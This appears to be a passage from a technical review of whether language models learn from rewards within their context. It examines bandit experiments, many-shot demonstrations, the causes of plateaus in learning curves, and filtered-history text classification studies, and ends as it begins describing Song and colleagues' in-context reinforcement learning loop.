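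Some support comes from Park and colleagues who, according to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, got both GPT-4 and GPT-4o to succeed on the same five-button problem by rescaling the losses in the history according to how likely each choice had been. Without the rescaling, both models failed. The hint to explore may matter too. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), which includes bandit tests of GPT-4, reports that models often commit early to a worse arm when the prompt does not tell them to explore.

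### One history in three formats

The ten presses in the UCB example show how the format divides the work between the model and the program that writes the prompt.

| Format | What the prompt contains | What the model still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw history | blue 1, green 0, blue 1, red 0, blue 0, green 1, blue 1, blue 0, green 0, blue 1 | Sort the results by button, count them, average them, allow for thin evidence, choose |
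| Summary | blue: 6 presses, average 0.67; green: 3 presses, average 0.33; red: 1 press, average 0.00 | Allow for thin evidence, choose |
| UCB statistics | blue: 0.67 and 0.62; green: 0.33 and 0.88; red: 0.00 and 1.52 | Add each pair, choose the largest sum |

The summary leaves out the order of the presses, which is irrelevant as long as the payoffs stay fixed. Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, make this precise. They call a format φ sufficient if

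lim (T → ∞) [ min Reg_φ(T)/T − min Reg_raw(T)/T ] = 0

where Reg(T) is the total regret after T pulls, and each minimum (strictly, an infimum) is over all agents that read the given format. In other words, the best possible agent does as well in the long run from the summary as from the full record. If a language model does better from the summary, this is because it makes better use of that text, since the summary contains no extra information about the arms. A flat curve with a raw history may therefore come from a failure to read the history, even in a model that would choose well if it had the averages.

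It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit the model with learning that the program did. When the history is given as UCB statistics, the program has already stored every reward, updated the averages and calculated each arm's exploration bonus. A model that could only add each arm's average to its bonus and pick the arm with the largest sum would reproduce UCB's entire improvement curve. It would also pass a reward ablation, because randomising the rewards before the program processes them would ruin its choices. The program and the model together would be doing inference-time reinforcement learning, but the model would contribute only the addition and the comparison.

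With five buttons, a summary of the history can fairly be seen as bookkeeping, like the notes and calculators people use while still learning. The model still has to decide when thin evidence justifies another try, which is where GPT-4 failed with the summary alone. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that averaging barely condenses the history when there are many arms, or when the best arm depends on the situation, because each arm, or each pairing of arm and situation, comes up only a few times. Somebody then has to design a better summary, which is a good part of the learning problem.

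### How much the statistics help

Nie and colleagues compared the three formats on 16 bandits with 5 or 20 arms, running each method 30 times. They report each method's win rate, the share of comparisons with other models and methods in which it earned significantly more reward.

| Format | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw history | 7.6% | 10.5% | 27.7% | 45.5% |
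| Summary | 10.5% | 5.3% | 34.8% | 60.0% |
| UCB statistics | 4.9% | 4.1% | 32.2% | 59.6% |

UCB had a win rate of 90.6%. Summaries helped the two larger models but hurt Gemma 9B. The UCB statistics helped the larger models no more than a plain summary did, even though they leave less for the model to work out. A model that always added the two UCB numbers would have matched UCB, so even Gemini 1.5 Pro evidently did something else much of the time. The effect also depended on the number of arms. For Flash, UCB statistics lowered the win rate from 33.6% to 26.6% with 5 arms but raised it from 21.9% to 37.9% with 20.

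A model can have a higher win rate without improving much over more pulls. Nie's group also tracked how often each method had chosen the best arm, averaged over the bandits with payoffs of 0 or 1. For UCB, the share rose from 32.7% after 100 pulls to 65.0% after 1,000. For Flash, it rose from 9.3% to 10.7% with summaries and from 14.4% to 16.8% with UCB statistics. The more processed format raised Flash's share at both points, but the share still grew little between them.

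For Pro, the format came closer to changing the shape of the curve. The group fitted each method's total regret after T pulls with the function

f(T) = λ₁·(log T)^c / Δ + β·T + λ₂

where Δ is the gap between the two best arms and the other symbols except T are fitted constants. If β is above zero, the agent keeps losing reward at a steady rate however long it plays. If β is zero, its losses per pull shrink towards nothing, as UCB's do. With a summary or UCB statistics, Pro came close to this second pattern, while the Gemma models kept losing at a steady rate with nearly every method.

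The largest gains came in contextual bandits, where the best arm depends on the situation. The models recommended films to users, and the prompt gave each user's age, occupation, location and a list of numbers describing their tastes. With raw histories, Flash won none of its comparisons and Pro won 7.1%. With UCB statistics, Flash won 46.4% and Pro won 64.3%. A program outside the model produces these statistics by fitting a regression for each film that predicts how a user with given tastes will rate it. The regression captures much of what there is to learn in this task, so the improvement is poor evidence that the models learned it.

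Nie's group also fine-tuned Flash (trained its weights further) on records of UCB playing bandits, much as in algorithm distillation. With raw histories, its win rate rose from 27.7% to 65.6%. So the raw histories contained the necessary information, and fine-tuning improved Flash's use of it.

### Prompts that a program assembles

The outside program can do more. *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration* (Brooks, Walls and colleagues, 2022) used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, in six small tasks, including a 3×3 maze and a game of catching a falling ball. Policy iteration is a classic reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward each action would lead to under the current policy, switches to the best action, and repeats.

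A program stored everything that happened in earlier episodes. Before each real move, it had Codex simulate what would follow each possible action. To predict a reward, it filled the prompt with past steps that used the same action, and it balanced them so that common rewards did not crowd out rare ones. To predict the agent's next move, it used stretches of recent episodes. The program then scored each action by the sum

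Q = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the simulated rewards and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. It carried out the action with the highest Q. Better moves entered the stored history, which improved the next simulations.

The system learned good policies in all six tasks. Versions without the balancing, or without the rules for selecting past steps, matched it in only some tasks. Codex predicted what would happen and imitated recent behaviour, while the program chose the examples and compared the actions. The title's claim therefore fits the whole system better than it fits the language model.

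### Newer models

These models are several generations old, and current ones can reason at length before they answer. According to *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues comparing models with people found that this reasoning made models more human-like in simple bandits with fixed payoffs. In more complex environments, the models still had trouble with directed exploration, or deliberately trying the options they know least about.

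*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which have a built-in thinking mode, and OLMo 3.1 32B, which was prompted to reason step by step. The three arms had average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25, and the prompt summarised the history as averages. Regret is scaled so that always choosing the worst arm gives 1. When the arms had meaningless labels and no noise, regret was 0.15 for Gemini, 0.16 for Qwen and 0.29 for OLMo. UCB's regret was 0.15, which is what an agent gets over ten choices if it tries each arm once and then stays with the best: (0 + 25 + 50) / (10 × 50).

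This looks like progress since GPT-4, but the task is far easier than the five-button problem, because trying each arm once reveals everything. Even GPT-4 had no suffix failures on an easier version of the button problem, with four buttons that paid 75% or 25% of the time. Austin's group found that format still matters for at least one recent reasoning model. By turn 9 of the three-arm problem, Qwen did better with a summary than with the full history.

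The names of the arms had a much larger effect. When the best arm was called "Highest" and the worst "Lowest", Qwen's regret in the plain bandit version was 0.00. It chose the best arm from the start, before it had seen any reward. When the group swapped the two labels, regret rose to 0.79 for Qwen and OLMo and to 0.27 for Gemini. A model can therefore have a perfect, flat curve because it follows the labels, and it can also keep choosing the worst arm for the same reason, despite the rewards it sees.

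In a harder task, a summary made little difference. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory search through 160,000 candidates with a limit of 60 noisy measurements. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, all with reasoning switched off, used 75% to 94% of their measurements to re-test candidates, compared with 24% to 38% for simple scripted strategies. Adding a summary to the prompt, with each candidate's number of readings, average and standard error, changed the models' share of re-tests by at most five percentage points.

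All three models re-tested less when given a list of untried candidates. They had lacked new options to try, and a summary of old results does not supply any. The models still spent half to nearly all of their measurements on re-tests when every reading was exact and a repeat could add no information, so noise was not the only cause.

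## Adding demonstrations: curves that rise or level off without trial and error

In the bandit experiments, the models chose their own actions and saw the rewards. An experimenter can instead fill the context with demonstrations, which are examples of the task done well by someone else, such as film reviews with the correct labels or games an expert played. While reading demonstrations, a model tries no actions and receives no rewards, so if it does better with more of them, it is learning in context but not by reinforcement. If demonstrations can produce a curve of a certain shape, then seeing that shape over a model's own episodes is weak evidence that the model is learning from reward.

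### Hundreds of worked examples

Short context windows used to limit prompts to a handful of examples, but longer ones made many-shot in-context learning possible, with hundreds or thousands of examples in one prompt. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), and *AdapShot* (2026) credits them with showing substantial gains from hundreds of examples. Their reasoning tasks included maths problems, science questions and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of puzzles and language problems. Gemini did better with many examples than with few on eight BBH tasks. However, the best result did not necessarily come with the most examples, as *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) points out.

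The type of task makes a large difference. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested 12 models on 21 tasks with prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Classification improved steadily with more examples, while translation and reasoning showed no clear trend. To find out why, the group removed either the 10% of examples most similar to the test question or the 10% least similar, and calculated

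SLR = average over prompt lengths of (score without the least similar) / (score without the most similar)

If a model scores 80% without the least similar examples and 64% without the most similar, the ratio of the two scores is 1.25. A ratio near 1 means similar examples matter about as much as the others. Ratios were high for classification tasks and close to 1 for most other tasks. A model can therefore produce a steadily rising classification curve largely by looking up similar cases, since a longer list of examples is more likely to contain one.

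In one of Agarwal's variants, the prompt lists problems without solutions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) report in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that this alone can improve performance substantially. Agarwal's group suggests that a list of maths problems may cue skills the model already has, in which case it would need the solutions only when the task is new. Lampinen and colleagues think the effect might extend to new tasks too, if the training data leaves few plausible ways to respond to such problems.

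This makes it harder to interpret curves drawn from a model's own attempts. Suppose a model works through 100 different maths problems in one context, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. At the hundredth problem, the context holds 99 earlier problems, 99 attempts and 99 rewards. If accuracy has risen, the earlier problems alone may have caused the rise. An experimenter can check by deleting the attempts and rewards and measuring how much of the gain remains. This is less of a concern when the model keeps retrying one problem, as in Kwon's programming experiment, because later episodes add no new problems. In a text-based game, though, each attempt may reveal new rooms and objects, which could help the model even if the score had no effect.

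Another of Agarwal's variants, "reinforced" in-context learning, is closer to trial and error. The model writes solutions to practice problems, and a program keeps those with the correct final answer as demonstrations. The program uses the reward to filter the attempts, but the model sees no scores or failures. A rise in performance would therefore show that the filtered examples are useful, but not that the model can learn from rewards.

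Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, repeated Agarwal's reasoning tests with GPT-4.1. Larger prompts raised its score by more than one percentage point on only eight BBH tasks. They did not improve its scores on the maths and science benchmarks, where it made more formatting errors when the prompts were long. On the MATH500 maths problems, the score of a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 86.3% with 8 examples to 82.3% with 400.

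On the eight BBH tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy averaged 87.1% with 8 examples and 91.0% with 100 or 150. Honda's group had GPT-4.1 condense the full set of examples into a short "cheat sheet". With this sheet and two examples, it scored 90.0% using prompts about one-twentieth as long, so a short text was enough to produce about three-quarters of the gain. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the group chose these tasks from single runs on at most 100 test questions, where one question changes a score by at least a percentage point.

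### Watching an expert play

Demonstrations can also cover tasks with many steps, which are closer to what reinforcement learning usually studies. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) put up to 512 complete episodes of expert play into the context, with up to 100 steps per episode and up to a million tokens in all. The models then played from new starting positions. The prompts did not explain the rules, and the models never saw a reward. The maximum number of episodes varied by model and task, and rate limits restricted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a single demonstration.

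| Task | Effect of more expert episodes |
| --- | --- |
| Phoenix, an Atari game | One helped most models slightly and more did not; no model beat random play |
| Chess against a very weak program | Little effect; the models lost almost every game |
| Easy crosswords | Little effect for most models; two got worse |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | One or two helped most models; more made them worse |
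| Tic-tac-toe | o1-mini and o1-preview rose to expert level at 256 episodes; most others barely beat random play |
| Walking to a target on a grid | Gemini models improved steadily with positions given as coordinates; most models got worse with a map drawn in text characters |

The tic-tac-toe result most weakens the inference from a rising curve to reinforcement learning. Two models given an expert's games improved over hundreds of episodes until they played as well as the expert, without receiving any reward. If the games had been their own, with a score after each, the same curve would have looked like strong evidence of learning from reward. But imitation alone explains less when a model starts from its own failures, because a beginner's games contain fewer good moves to copy than an expert's.

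Format mattered in the grid task, as it did in the bandit experiments. The coordinates and the text map both give the player's and the target's positions, but the Gemini 1.5 Pro curve rose with one and fell with the other.

Ruoss and colleagues also checked whether the models could use a demonstration. They put one episode in the context and tested the models on that same episode, so the models could do well by copying the expert's actions. Every model except o1-mini did well, so a general inability to copy actions does not explain the flat curves. However, a test with one episode cannot show whether a model would find the right actions among hundreds. On the cheetah task and the text map, the extra episodes led to worse actions rather than more illegal ones. The group calls this "in-context interference" and does not determine its cause.

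### Learning a new rule without reward

Song and colleagues argued that memorised tasks cannot explain improvement on tasks unlike those in pretraining. Even if that is right, a model might learn the new task from examples, without using rewards. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests this kind of learning with altered arithmetic, in which the ordinary answer is correct only about 20% of the time. With no examples, the models scored around 20%. As the number of examples increased, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano improved steadily until around 32 examples, then levelled off through the maximum of 512. They would have stayed at around 20% if they had only recognised the task as arithmetic and applied the usual rules. The two smallest models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, showed no clear improvement.

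Models that reason before answering also seem to benefit more from long lists of worked solutions. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 examples with the reasoning written out. On maths and a detective-story task, models without a reasoning mode had unstable results and often got worse, even at 70 billion parameters, while reasoning models mostly improved. In geometry, Qwen3-14B rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, and its reasoning became 24% shorter. With its reasoning mode switched off, it reached 65.8% with 128 examples. The comparison with demonstrations is therefore more important for newer models, which are more likely to improve without any reward.

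Chung's group also put the same examples in five random orders. In the reasoning tasks, the order affected accuracy more as the number of examples grew. The episodes in a single run come in only one order, so a rise or fall may partly reflect that order. Averaging over many runs reduces this problem.

### Why a curve levels off early

Learning from reward and learning from demonstrations can both stop early for at least four reasons. A different observation helps to identify each one.

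| Cause of the plateau | Observation that points to it |
| --- | --- |
| The examples only identify a task the model already knows | Random labels, or problems without answers, give almost the same score |
| The task has reached its ceiling | The best known method scores no higher on the same questions |
| New examples repeat old information | A more varied set of the same size gives a higher score |
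| The model cannot use more | Another learner keeps improving with the same examples |

Honda and colleagues favour the first explanation for their flat maths and science results, that GPT-4.1 may already know the material and so need only a few examples. The problems-only prompt would test this directly. If GPT-4.1 did as well with 8 unsolved problems as with 8 solved ones, the solutions would be adding little. A new task does not guarantee a rising curve. In Pan and colleagues' arbitrary-symbol tests, the curves were flatter for natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) than for the easier task of judging sentiment.

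*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) includes a rule that models could read directly from the examples, and accuracy reached 100% after five examples. For five other rules, which depended on non-linear combinations of hidden quantities, accuracy averaged 11% after 5 examples and 14% after both 10 and 20. Both curves are nearly flat from 5 to 20 examples, but only the first has reached an obvious ceiling. Fitting a conventional program to the same 20 examples could show whether they contain enough information to work out each rule.

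Repetition is harder to spot because two examples can differ in wording and still teach the same thing. *From Few to Many* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each example contributed to Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on three BBH tasks. On one task, fewer than 20 of the highest-ranked examples gave almost the same accuracy as all 42. The group concludes that a large set often helps because it is more likely to include the few examples that matter, and that accuracy may level off once there are no more of these to add. Some plateaus may also come from the experiment's design, since Zou's group repeated examples when a task had too few to fill the context window.

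When a task has many classes, additional examples keep providing new information for longer. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) used language models to detect illicit promotion online. Performance levelled off at about 16 to 32 examples when the models chose between two classes, but was still rising at 128 when there were more.

The fourth cause is easiest to see when one model improves and another does not. In *QCalEval* (2026), models classified plots from the calibration of quantum computers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 44.4 with no examples to 84.7 with five, while all five Qwen3.5 models did best with one example and then got worse. Gemini kept improving, so neither a ceiling nor a lack of new information can explain the Qwen models' decline. Fine-tuning can provide a similar comparison. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), it kept improving performance as the data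 grew, while adding examples to the context eventually reduced performance.

A curve can also level off for several reasons at once. In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested whether 15 models could work out hidden functions from 4 to 2,048 pairs of inputs and outputs. Most models stopped improving at 256 pairs or fewer, although they had room for more, and the best reached less than 70% accuracy. Yan's group thinks that less informative examples draw the model's attention away from the useful ones. But 256 pairs may also be enough to determine a simple function. Further pairs would then add little, and the model would have failed to use information it already had. A longer prompt can itself lower accuracy. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), extra demonstrations first raised accuracy and then pushed it below the level reached without any.

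### Predicting fifty points from five

A short curve may not show whether a plateau is coming. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model's accuracy is 40%, 48%, 53%, 57% and 60% after one to five examples. Two quite different formulas match all five figures when rounded:

A(n) = 39.7 + 12.4·ln n

B(n) = 67 − 37.5·0.72^n

| Number of examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
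| Formula A | 40% | 48% | 53% | 57% | 60% | 68% | 77% | 89% |
| Formula B | 40% | 48% | 53% | 57% | 60% | 66% | 67% | 67% |

If the true curve follows B, a researcher who fits A to the first five points will overestimate accuracy after fifty more examples by 22 percentage points. A straight line predicts even worse, because the best fit rises by 4.9 points per example and passes 100% at the thirteenth. Testing ten examples instead of five would hardly help, because the two formulas are then less than three points apart, which is within the standard error for 100 test questions. The same uncertainty affects experiments such as Lin's, where only three episodes fit in the context.

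A fit to early points can also greatly underestimate later accuracy. Suppose a model sorts messages into 50 equally common categories and gets a category right only if it has seen an example of it. After n random examples, its expected accuracy is 1 − 0.98^n, or about 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% for the first five. A logarithmic curve like A, fitted to these points, predicts about 20% after 55 examples, but the model's expected accuracy would be about 67%.

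## Text classification: thousands of guesses with feedback

In the many-shot experiments, someone else supplied the correct answers. Monea and colleagues (first posted 2024, revised 2025) tested what happens when the model has to find them itself. The model reads a short text, guesses its category, and is told only whether the guess was right, so a wrong guess does not reveal the correct category. This is a contextual bandit in which each text is a situation, each category is an arm and each guess is a complete episode.

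The runs are the longest of the cases here, at 5,000 episodes for the two TREC datasets and 10,000 for the other three. The group measured accuracy on separate test texts every 500 steps.

| Dataset | Texts | Categories | Accuracy of blind guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC | Factual questions, by type of answer | 6 | 16.7% |
| TREC-fine | The same questions, in finer types | 50 | 2.0% |
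| NLU | Requests to a home assistant | 68 | 1.5% |
| Banking77 | Customers' questions to a bank | 77 | 1.3% |
| CLINC150 | Requests to a general assistant | 150 | 0.7% |

Each episode has a new text, so the model cannot succeed by repeating its last answer, as it can in the box game. It has to apply what worked on earlier texts to similar new ones. For example, if "card arrival" was the correct label for "Where is my new card?", the model can use that label again for "My card still hasn't come."

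### Which guesses stay in view

The group compared three ways of building the prompt. The simplest, called Naive, includes every past episode as a triple of text, guess and feedback. Naive+ includes only the episodes in which the guess was right. Stochastic also leaves out the failures, but it includes each success with probability 0.1 and draws a new sample for each text.

Naive learned poorly. With Stochastic, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 6.2% to 72.2% on Banking77.

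Failures are a burden partly because they far outnumber successes. At an accuracy of 6.2%, about 94 of the first 100 guesses are wrong, so a Naive prompt consists mostly of texts paired with wrong categories. The feedback marks them as wrong, but a model that tends to copy what it sees will still copy mostly errors, so its next hundred guesses will be mostly wrong too.

The failures also contain very little information. If all 77 categories are equally likely, a correct guess identifies the right one and provides log₂ 77 = 6.3 bits, while a wrong guess rules out only one and provides log₂(77/76) = 0.019 bits. So the six successes in those first hundred episodes provide about 38 bits in total, and the 94 failures about 1.8. With TREC's six categories, a failure provides 0.26 bits, about a tenth as much as a success. Discarding failures therefore loses little information when there are many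 categories, but it would have badly hurt the agent in the box game, where it learned by elimination.

This calculation somewhat understates how much a model could learn from wrong guesses. A model rarely assigns equal probability to all 77 categories, and finding out that its top guess is wrong is more informative than ruling out a category it would never have picked. A model that reasoned well about its errors could use this information. The 2024 version of the paper attributed Naive's failure to poor exploration, while the 2025 version points to the models' limited ability to reason about their errors. Both explanations could be true, since a model that doesn't learn from a wrong guess is less likely to try another category.

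### When the window fills

Ten thousand episodes may not fit in the context window, and the three procedures use up the space at different rates. If each episode takes up 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the window holds 128,000, it has room for 3,200 episodes. Naive fills it at step 3,200. Naive+ fills it after 3,200 successes, which is at step 6,400 if accuracy averages 50%. Stochastic would need about 32,000 successes, so it never fills the window in a run of 10,000 episodes.

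Once the window is full, the visible history stops growing, and any further improvement has to come from better examples in the same space. A plateau that starts around this point might therefore be caused by the window's size, even if the model could still learn from more examples. If rerunning the experiment with a shorter window makes the plateau start earlier and at a lower accuracy, the window is probably the cause.

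Stochastic prompts contain few examples at first. If Qwen's accuracy had stayed at 6.2% for the first 100 steps, it would have had about six successes. The chance that the next prompt included none of them is 0.9⁶ = 0.53, so the model would have guessed without examples about half the time. If its accuracy had stayed between 6.2% and 72.2% throughout the run, it would have finished with between 620 and 7,220 successes, and a prompt at that point would have included 62 to 722 of them on average. The number of examples in the prompt therefore grows with experience, but about a tenth as fast as the number of successes.

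### Why a sample can beat the whole record

A longer list of correct examples doesn't necessarily help, because the model's guesses determine which examples it collects, and a fixed list can keep it making the same mistake.

Suppose the model confuses questions about a lost card with questions about a card that has not arrived. It has one correct example of the second kind, and whenever that example is in the prompt, it labels lost-card questions "card arrival". Naive+ includes the example in every prompt until the window fills, so the model keeps making the same wrong guess. The filter discards each wrong guess, so the examples in the next prompt are the same. Stochastic leaves the example out of 90% of prompts, and in some of those the model may guess "lost or stolen card" instead, which would give it its first correct example of that category.

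So the random sample makes the model explore without being told to. The effect weakens as successes accumulate. With ten misleading examples in the record, 35% of prompts (0.9¹⁰) contain none of them, but with fifty, only 0.5% do.

Sampling also has a drawback, because the prompt often leaves out correct answers the model has already given. After one correct lost-card answer, the next prompt has only a 10% chance of including it. After ten, the chance of including at least one is 65%, and after thirty it is 96%. A keep probability of 0.1 therefore suits a long run in which each category comes up many times. In a run of 50 episodes, it would leave very few past episodes in the prompt.

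Another drawback of drawing a fresh sample for each text is the extra computation. When a prompt only grows at the end, a program can store the model's calculations for the earlier part and reuse them. A fresh sample changes the prompt from the beginning, so the model has to process all of it again.

### Sudden dips

The improvement curves did not always rise smoothly. Accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly and then recovered, and Stochastic is partly a remedy for this instability.

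Its steadier curves may have a purely statistical cause. Suppose that one in ten sets of examples is bad and lowers accuracy by 40 points. If every text in a test comes with the same history, as it can under Naive+, one test in ten shows a drop of 40 points. If each text comes with its own random sample, about a tenth of the prompts in every test are bad, and accuracy falls by about four points each time. The average loss is the same, but only the first curve has dips. A smoother curve alone is therefore not evidence of more learning.

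Monea's group measured stability with a rank correlation, which compares the order of the tests in time with their order by accuracy. The usual version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tests and d is the difference between a test's place in time and its place in the ranking by accuracy. It equals 1 if accuracy rises at every test and −1 if it always falls. A run of 10,000 steps with a test every 500 has 20 tests. If accuracy rises throughout, except that the fifteenth test falls to the bottom of the ranking, Σd² is 14·1² + 14² = 210 and ρ is 0.84.

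This measure ignores the size of each change. A model that gains a tenth of a point at every test scores a perfect 1, while one that learns everything between the first and second tests and then varies only by chance averages about 0.14, even if it learned far more. The correlation is useful for comparing two procedures that reach similar accuracy, but it penalises fast learning followed by a plateau.

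### Removing or reversing the feedback

To find out whether the models were using the rewards, the group ran the same procedures with the feedback removed or reversed. They describe the gains that remained as negligible. This is true of Naive, whose accuracy stayed flat or fell, but Naive had learned so little with correct feedback that there was hardly any gain to lose. Stochastic still improved:

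| Dataset | Start | End, without feedback | End, reversed feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking77 | 17.2% | 30.8% | 28.2% |
| CLINC150 | 24.6% | 38.8% | 44.8% |

These gains of 11 to 20 points are too large to be sampling error in the test set. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test texts. With that many, each accuracy would have a standard error of about two points.

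So part of the rise under Stochastic does not depend on correct feedback. The prompts still contain real questions and the names of real categories, which may be enough for the model to infer what kind of answer to give. This is the task recognition described earlier. Wrong guesses can also help with it, especially if they are near misses.

It probably accounts for only a minor part of the improvement with correct feedback. Qwen gained 66 points on Banking77 with correct feedback, compared with 14 and 11 in the two ablated runs. The comparison is rough because the ablated runs started at a higher accuracy and had less room to improve. Still, correct feedback clearly matters here, whereas Kwon and colleagues found that reversing the feedback made little difference when failures stayed in the context.

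Reversing the feedback also has a different effect in each procedure. In Naive, it changes only the marks on the episodes the model sees. In Stochastic, the feedback determines which episodes the model sees, so if the filter uses the reversed marks, it removes every correct guess and keeps the wrong ones. The loss of accuracy would then show that the model needs good examples, but not that it uses the rewards.

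### Labels without meaning

Label names such as "card arrival" reveal much of the answer. In another test, the group replaced them with meaningless labels, so the model could not use its knowledge of banking or English to choose one. On CLINC150, Llama's accuracy with Naive+ rose from 0.8%, about chance, to 27.6%.

A final accuracy of 27.6% sounds poor, but the task leaves little room for anything better. Consider a simple agent that can tell perfectly which requests belong together. It guesses a label at random until it gets one right for a category, and from then on it always uses that label. With K equally common categories, a text comes from a given category with probability 1/K, and a random guess is right with probability 1/K. The chance that the agent solves a given unsolved category in one step is therefore 1/K², and its accuracy after t steps is about

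A(t) = 1 − e^(−t/K²)

For CLINC150, K² is 22,500, so the agent's accuracy after 10,000 steps is about 36%, compared with about 81% for Banking77's 77 categories. Llama thus got about three-quarters as far on CLINC150 as an agent that never confuses two categories and never forgets a success. Its accuracy fell short of 100% mostly because a random guess among 150 labels is rarely right.

An agent could do better, reaching about 44% accuracy, if it never guessed a label it already knew belonged to another category. It could also reach about 44% by never repeating a wrong label for the same category, but it would need to remember its failures, which Naive+ removes from the prompt. Removing failures may help a model that handles them badly and hinder one that handles them well.

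Pan's group had already shown that larger models can learn arbitrary labels from a list of correct examples. Here the model had to produce those examples itself, at first by luck. The result is therefore better evidence of trial and error than the Banking77 curve, where meaningful label names helped the model guess.

### Smaller models and their own histories

Monea's group tested models from 500 million to 70 billion parameters, and the smaller ones levelled off at lower accuracy. These runs cannot show whether the smaller models were unable to use more examples, because each model collects its own examples from its successes. Over 10,000 steps, a model with an average accuracy of 30% collects 3,000 successes, and one with 70% collects 7,000. With Stochastic, their final prompts would contain about 300 and 700 of these successes, respectively.

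The examples also differ in kind, because a model collects most of them from the categories it finds easy. If it gets one category right half the time and another 1% of the time, then after 100 texts from each it has about 50 examples of the easy category and one of the hard category, though it needs more examples of the hard one. A weak model may therefore level off because its list leaves out the hard categories, or because it cannot learn from a long list. Giving it a larger model's history would test which explanation is right. If its accuracy rose to the larger model's level, the problem would have been finding correct answers.

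### Does the filter do the learning?

After filtering, the prompt contains only texts paired with their correct categories, like an ordinary many-shot prompt. Every example is marked "correct", so a researcher could delete that word without removing any information, because the reward has already determined which examples are included. On this view, the model does in-context learning from labelled examples, and an outside program turns its guesses into those examples. The poor results with Naive support this. There the prompt contains the wrong guesses as well as the same successes, but the model has to separate the good guesses from the bad ones itself, and it mostly fails to benefit from the extra information.

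On the other hand, the model itself produced every correct label in its context, and was told only whether each guess was right. A system that tries actions, keeps those that earn a reward and becomes more likely to choose them again is doing what reinforcement learning programs do. The simplest methods for training a network with rewards of 0 and 1 multiply each weight change by the reward, so failures change nothing. That selection also happens outside the network, and people still call these methods reinforcement learning.

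There is a mathematical version of this argument for training on filtered data. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain that imitating a filtered set of examples maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when rewards are sparse. A short derivation shows why. Let q be the policy that made the attempts, π the policy in training, and R(a) the reward for action a, either 0 or 1. The expected reward of π is

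J(π) = E_q[ R(a)·π(a)/q(a) ]

Since u ≥ 1 + ln u for any positive u, it follows that

J(π) ≥ E_q[ R(a)·(1 + ln π(a) − ln q(a)) ]

The only term on the right that depends on π is E_q[R(a)·ln π(a)]. Failures have R = 0 and drop out, which leaves the log-probability that π assigns to the successful actions. Imitating the successes means raising exactly this quantity. For example, if q picks each of two labels half the time and one of them is right, a policy that picks the right one 90% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9, and the lower bound is about 0.79.

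This result concerns training that changes the weights. A model that reads examples in its prompt doesn't necessarily maximise their log-probability, so the bound does not apply to Monea's experiments. But the result weakens the objection that selecting successes and imitating them is too simple to count as reinforcement learning.

I think the disagreement mostly goes away once we specify what is doing the learning. The model and the filter together do inference-time reinforcement learning, and the result with meaningless labels is hard to explain otherwise. Filtered prompts give little support to Song and colleagues' stronger claim that the network's forward pass itself implements a reinforcement learning algorithm, because the network never has to distinguish rewarded guesses from unrewarded ones. A direct test would give one model another model's filtered successes, with the same number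 of examples per category. If it did as well with these as with its own, the context would be working as an ordinary list of demonstrations, and the model's own trial and error would matter only for producing that list.

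## Repeated attempts with scores: the 2025 claim that reward is enough

Song and colleagues make the most direct case that an ordinary language model does reinforcement learning as it runs, in a paper first posted in May 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. In the classification experiments, models learned poorly when their wrong guesses stayed in the prompt. Song and colleagues keep every failure in the prompt, because they regard learning from failure as a key feature of reinforcement learning, and they still report large gains. Their model also retries one task, whereas the classification models met a new text each time.

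### The loop

A program repeats four steps:

1. It builds a prompt from the task, all earlier attempts with their rewards, and a short instruction.
2. The model writes a new attempt.
3. A scorer gives the attempt one or more numbers. The scorer can be a fixed rule, a separate model, or the same model with a different prompt.
4. The program adds the attempt to the record, with the word "Reward" in front of each number.

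The program does not use reward to select, reorder or summarise attempts. The group kept it this simple so that any improvement would come from the model and not from the code around it. The filtered prompts in the classification runs did not rule out the code as a source of improvement.

The instruction is either to explore, by writing something "completely different" from all earlier attempts, or to exploit, by using those attempts to get a higher reward. In the version called ICRL Preset, the program alternates between the two instructions. In ICRL Autonomous, the prompt includes both options every time and the model picks one.

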